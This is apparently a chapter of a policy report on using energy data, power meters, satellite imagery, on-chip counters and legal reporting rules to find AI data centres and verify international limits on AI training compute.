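It is also unclear how well these methods would work on new chips. All the measurements come from NVIDIA GPUs, so Google's TPUs and the AI chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei have not been tested. Wang and colleagues found that the H100 and H200 train in shorter, more regular steps than older GPUs, with steeper changes in power, which should make training easier to detect. The GB200's power-smoothing controls could make it harder.

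## Energy reporting and power meters in compute governance

A government or treaty partner could use energy data to find large computing sites, cap how much computation a site can do, or check what an operator declares. Finding a site takes only a rough estimate of its power use, which an outsider can sometimes get without the operator's help. Enforcing a cap requires trustworthy readings wherever power enters the site. Checking a declaration is hardest because the verifier must infer from the readings what the chips did.

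### Finding large sites

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, so a 100 MW site needs equipment to bring in 100 MW of power and remove about 100 MW of heat. Much of that equipment stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses two case studies to test how much analysts can learn from overhead images.

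One is a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and free satellite images with ten-metre pixels confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. (Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".)

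Photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although xAI had permits for only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12. Analysts also counted the site's chillers and cooling towers, and Epoch AI's method converted those counts into an estimated power draw of 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity was 300 MW. An H100 with its share of the server and the building draws about 1,260 W, so the estimate corresponds to 160,000 to 400,000 H100s. An estimate like this can show that a site matters, but its range is too wide to enforce a limit on the site's chips.

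Grid records can understate or overstate how much power data centers use. When Colossus opened, they would have missed most of its power supply, which came from gas turbines. In Texas, developers have requested far more power than they will ever use. Permits for turbines and diesel generators help account for the power that grid records miss, but the Memphis photographs showed that a company can install more than its permit allows.

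Smaller sites are much harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and doubts that analysts could find all of those without knowing where to look, because many look like warehouses. A smaller data centre may occupy part of an existing office or factory and share a substation with its neighbours.

A developer can spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, so sixteen such sites would draw about as much power as a 100 MW campus.

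Sources disagree about how useful thermal imaging would be for detecting undeclared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it as a detection method. The Federation of American Scientists treats it as a subject for future research, though it expects useful detail from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 whose thermal images have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Even a clear thermal image shows only that a building is hot, not whether its computers are running AI training, climate simulations or financial models.

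Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than buildings, since only a few companies make them. Inspectors would count the existing chips, then use cameras to detect any that left. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a registry that records a unique identifier and an owner for each chip. If occasional physical inspections are enough, the identifier can be as simple as a photographed patch of glitter glued to the chip, whose pattern is hard to reproduce. Power data would then serve as a cross-check. If a site drew 50 MW with only 5,000 registered H100s, its operator would need to explain the 44 MW those chips don't account for.

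### A limit in megawatts

Suppose an agreement caps a site at 100 MW, measured where power enters and including any on-site generators. Over 90 days the site can use

100 MW × 90 days = 7.8 × 10^14 J, or 216 GWh

At the 3.2 pJ per useful FLOP worked out earlier for a site full of H100s, that allows about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the energy efficiency of the site's chips improves by 40% a year and everything else stays the same, the cap gets looser every year:

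| Years later | Energy per useful FLOP | Computation in 90 days at 100 MW | Cap that would still allow only 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 pJ | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 100 MW |
| 1 | 2.3 pJ | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 71 MW |
| 3 | 1.2 pJ | 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 36 MW |
| 5 | 0.6 pJ | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 19 MW |

The 40% figure is the trend for leading new chips. An operator that keeps its old chips would improve more slowly, but a negotiator would have to plan for one that replaces them.

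A power cap also doesn't limit how long a training run lasts. The same site could do twice as much computation in 180 days as in 90, so an agreement to limit the size of a training run would have to cap energy as well as power. At 100 MW, the site could pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days. Keeping it below that threshold for a year would require a cap of about 1 MW, which would shut down many ordinary data centres.

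The usual alternatives are a limit on operations or on chips:

| Unit of the limit | What the verifier has to establish | What weakens the limit over time |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | Power entering through every feed and from every generator | Chips do more operations per joule |
| FLOP | Operations in each training run | Better algorithms get more capability from each operation |
| Number of chips | How many chips there are, and which model | Each new chip is faster |

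About 79,000 H100s fit within a 100 MW power cap. If the operator replaced them one for one with B200s, a limit on the number of chips would allow 2.2 times as much computation at peak speed. The power cap would allow only about 1.6 times as much, because B200s draw more power and fewer would fit. Better algorithms weaken chip limits, power caps and FLOP thresholds, but new hardware doesn't change how much computation a FLOP threshold allows.

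A megawatt cap is attractive because the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the software. If every cable into the building passes through equipment that can carry only 100 MW in total, the operator can't exceed the limit by misreporting what its chips do. But the cap restricts answering users as much as training, and it favours whoever has the best chips. On data-sheet figures, a country with B200s would get almost three times as much 16-bit computation from each megawatt as one with A100s, so a rival that can't buy the newest chips would have good reason to refuse equal caps.

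A cap on each site is also easy to avoid by building more sites. A cap on a country's total would prevent this, but only if the verifier could find all the sites.

### Six layers of verification

A verifier can use more than power meters to check what a declared site is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of evidence. They are intended for agreements between rival states and for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

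| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of the programs it ran | A skilled operator may break them, and flaws in hardware are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power and other physical signals | Readings convert only roughly into operations |
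| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff reveal inconsistencies under questioning | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself once fully built, so the sensor layer needs more than meters. A meter can't show whether a declared training run produced the declared model, so the verifier also re-runs randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers it trusts. Sensors then show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing on the site. Neither step can find an undeclared site, so the layer also includes chip tracking from the factory onwards.

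Re-running a small sample of a training run can be enough to detect invented segments. If an operator invented 1% of the segments, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them. The operator must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose, and Harack and colleagues explain how a cryptographic commitment ensures this. The operator first hands over a short code calculated from its complete records. The code reveals nothing about the records, but the operator can't alter them after the verifier picks a few segments without producing a different code.

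But a segment that reproduces correctly may still be fraudulent, since an operator could write code or data that yields the expected answer without the claimed training. Baker and colleagues list testing for such tricks as an unsolved problem.

### Three ways to account for computing time

Baker and colleagues set out three methods for comparing the declared work with what the sensors record.

The simplest uses the meter only to count how many hours each chip was active. The verifier then calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken at the best utilisation anyone could achieve. Take a declared run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s, with a best achievable utilisation of 50%. It should take

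10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 3,600 × 0.5) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

If the meters show 7.0 million chip-hours, 1.4 million are unexplained, enough for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But an honest operator that reached only 40% utilisation would also have used 7.0 million. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could help such operators improve their utilisation. That would remove the false alarm but would give technical knowledge to a rival.

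Another method converts power readings into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues thought that small margins of error might be possible for any given type of work. Kimpson and colleagues have since tested the idea on an A100 and found that, without further safeguards, the margin of error can exceed the chip's whole capacity.

This method is easier to cheat when an operator's servers use different chips. Suppose that, for the same meter reading, one server can do either 100 units of work A or 200 of work B, while another can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually do 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It could then produce all the declared results and still have 100 undeclared units of each type of work. To prevent this, the verifier could require operators to assign each type of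 work to the server that does it best, at least approximately.

The remaining method compares the pattern of power over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that identifying work from power alone would probably be difficult against a determined state, but might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code and could record correctly labelled examples. The detection experiments described in the previous section support both parts of that judgement. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might compress the declared work into fewer chip-hours while reproducing its expected power pattern, and use the remaining chip-hours for other work.

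Scher and Thiergart think another approach is more promising. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while text answers contain very little. A verifier could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but tightly limit the rate at which data enters or leaves each group. A group could then still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, plus inspections to check for added cables.

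### Who owns, seals and reads the meter

Utilities already have sealed billing meters at the edge of most sites. These meters may be a good starting point for domestic regulation, because a utility has little reason to help a customer deceive the government. Their readings are much less convincing between rival states, where the government that controls the utility may itself be breaking the agreement.

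Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a single, simple meter design and publish it. Because the verifier's main fear is that the operator will tamper with the meters, the verifier would obtain them through a supply chain it trusts, put them in enclosures that show any attempt to open them, and inspect a random sample. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and could compare the readings with the size of the cooling system.

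The operator fears that the meters will contain a hidden microphone, a transmitter or a switch that could shut down the site, so it would be allowed to scan every meter and take some of them apart. The meters would have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site, accompanied by the operator's staff, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

Meters closer to the chips give smaller errors because they record less of the power used by the site's other equipment, but they cost more to install. A meter on each chip may require changes to the server. One meter per rack at Meta's site, which has 83,000 GPUs in racks of 36, would require about 2,300 meters.

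Inspectors can't visit every chip often, since there are millions of them. Harack and colleagues think the workload becomes manageable if inspectors check a site's equipment thoroughly once, then return for repairs, suspicious events and random samples. They consider these visits less revealing than those the United States and the Soviet Union accepted under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because a person walking through a data centre sees cabinets and cables and learns nothing about the models inside.

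Their own plan relies on purpose-built verification hardware in each data centre, not on power meters. It also relies on a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where computers can examine confidential records and release only agreed answers. They estimate that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. Scher and Thiergart also expect most mechanisms to need years of development, though they argue that governments willing to admit inspectors could start sooner.

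### What a meter gives away

A power record can show when a training run started, how long each step takes, how often the run fails and how well the operator uses its chips. Competitors would pay for that information, even though the record contains no model weights or training data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that leaks from monitoring could speed up the race an agreement was meant to slow, because developers would learn from one another's breakthroughs and even the fear of leaks might make them hurry.

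Collecting or releasing less meter data is the usual way to limit what it reveals, but the verifier can't simply ask for the least revealing data. A daily total hides the training steps, and the site-wide detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs at least two readings a second. A computer at the site could instead analyse the detailed readings and report only whether they match the declaration, and the operator could check that nothing else leaves the building. The operator would still have to trust the computer not to leak data, and the verifier would have to trust its answer.

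Military sites are a harder case, because even the location and size of a computing cluster may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could take public responsibility for a chip without revealing exactly where it is. A similar compromise is harder with a fixed power meter, because someone has to visit it.

Governments could also abuse the system. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authority listen to encrypted calls. Privacy concerns and design weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues conclude from this that any monitoring of AI chips needs firm limits from the start. They would exempt gaming cards and other low-risk hardware, define in law who may see which data, and provide for court review. In an international system, changes to the monitoring hardware could require approval from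 several countries. A power meter is less of a threat than the Clipper chip was, because it can't read messages or switch anything off. A system that can also disable chips needs much stricter control.

### Metering inside the chip

If a chip counted its own operations, there would be no need to convert joules to FLOP. To convince an outside verifier, the chip would have to attest the count, which means signing it with a secret digital key so that the verifier can tell that it came from that chip and was not altered on the way.

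The signature is the easy part. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a secure signing module will sign false data as readily as true data if someone has tampered with the input. A trustworthy meter would therefore need:

- a counter that the operator's software can't pause, reset or bypass
- a protected connection between the counter and the signing module
- a key that nobody can extract or copy to another chip
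- protection against physical tampering, including while the power is off

One proposal for the last two is to surround the electronics with an enclosure that needs no battery and generate the key from the enclosure's tiny manufacturing variations. Drilling through the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer produce the key.

Baker and colleagues doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough. NVIDIA's chips lack a region used only for security functions, and a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Software updates can't fix most hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External meters are easier to improve, because a manufacturer can design them for security alone and fit them to chips already in use.

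The two kinds of meter would work well together. If an operator made the on-chip counter report too few operations, the external meter would still record the energy used by the unreported ones, and a large enough mismatch between the two readings would be noticeable. Kimpson and colleagues expect that tamper-resistant counters would narrow their bound on undeclared compute, although nobody has measured by how much.

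### What the law requires operators to report

Existing reporting rules come from energy policy and say little about how operators use their chips.

| Rule or survey | Information | Frequency | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Installed power, total energy, energy used by computing equipment, water, waste heat and renewable energy | Yearly | European database; the public sees combined figures |
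| EU AI Act | Known or estimated energy use of a general-purpose model | Kept current and supplied on request | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| US pilot survey | Energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling | Pilot, voluntary | Energy Information Administration |
| Proposed US survey | The same, plus on-site generation and separate figures for training and inference | Continuing, mandatory | Energy Information Administration; the public sees anonymised figures |

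The Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, which is enough to power fewer than 500 H100s, so it covers sites far too small for satellites to identify. But it exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and it doesn't require operators to report what the computing was for.

The AI Act requires energy documentation for each model rather than each building. Under Annex XI, developers must document the computation used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. Such an estimate can't be used to check the declared computation, because a developer that understated its FLOP would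 understate its energy by the same proportion. An independent check would require a metered energy figure.

The United States has no comparable federal requirement. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, launched a voluntary pilot survey in March 2026, covering 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia. According to *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's June 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the agency plans a second voluntary survey and intends eventually to make a national one mandatory. No law requires the agency to make the survey mandatory.

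State rules mostly concern new grid connections. Under Texas's Senate Bill 6 of 2025, large users must tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state and about their backup generators. Governor Abbott's audit in 2026 required more information, but it was a one-off. Neither measure records what a finished data centre does.

Maksimov wants Congress to require the survey, with training and inference as separate categories, to improve grid planning. The case for this is strong, since a 2024 review of thirteen large operators found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Most of the largest companies report a single total for the whole organisation, which for Amazon can include warehouses and grocery stores.

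Operators object that detailed figures are trade secrets. Maksimov replies that the EIA could combine and anonymise the data before publishing it. That works for energy statistics, but a verifier needs the figures for each named site, so it would need confidential access to the operators' original reports to the EIA.

Even those returns would not reveal much about individual training runs. A 100 MW site running at full power uses 876 GWh a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9 GWh at 3.2 pJ per operation, or 1% of that. A hot summer that raised the site's PUE from 1.20 to 1.21 would add about 7 GWh. An annual total wouldn't show which had happened, and it doesn't show the training cadence. Splitting the total into training and inference doesn't solve the problem, because the operator decides how to classify the energy. In reinforcement learning, for example, it could count the energy used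 to generate attempts as either.

Mandatory returns could still help a verifier indirectly by putting an operator's claims on record, where employees could compare them with what they know. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that whistleblowers confidentially review the parts of a declaration that concern their own work.

Grid reliability rules might eventually provide more useful measurements. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about data centres in May 2026. Its standards don't bind data centres, and most large users have no real-time monitoring, so investigators rely on recorders installed nearby after a sudden loss of load. Maksimov proposes extending the standards to large users, who would then have to supply real-time consumption data. If the readings were frequent enough, they might show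 the cadence of a training run as well as a grid fault. A verifier would still need permission to use the data and proof that the operator hadn't altered it.
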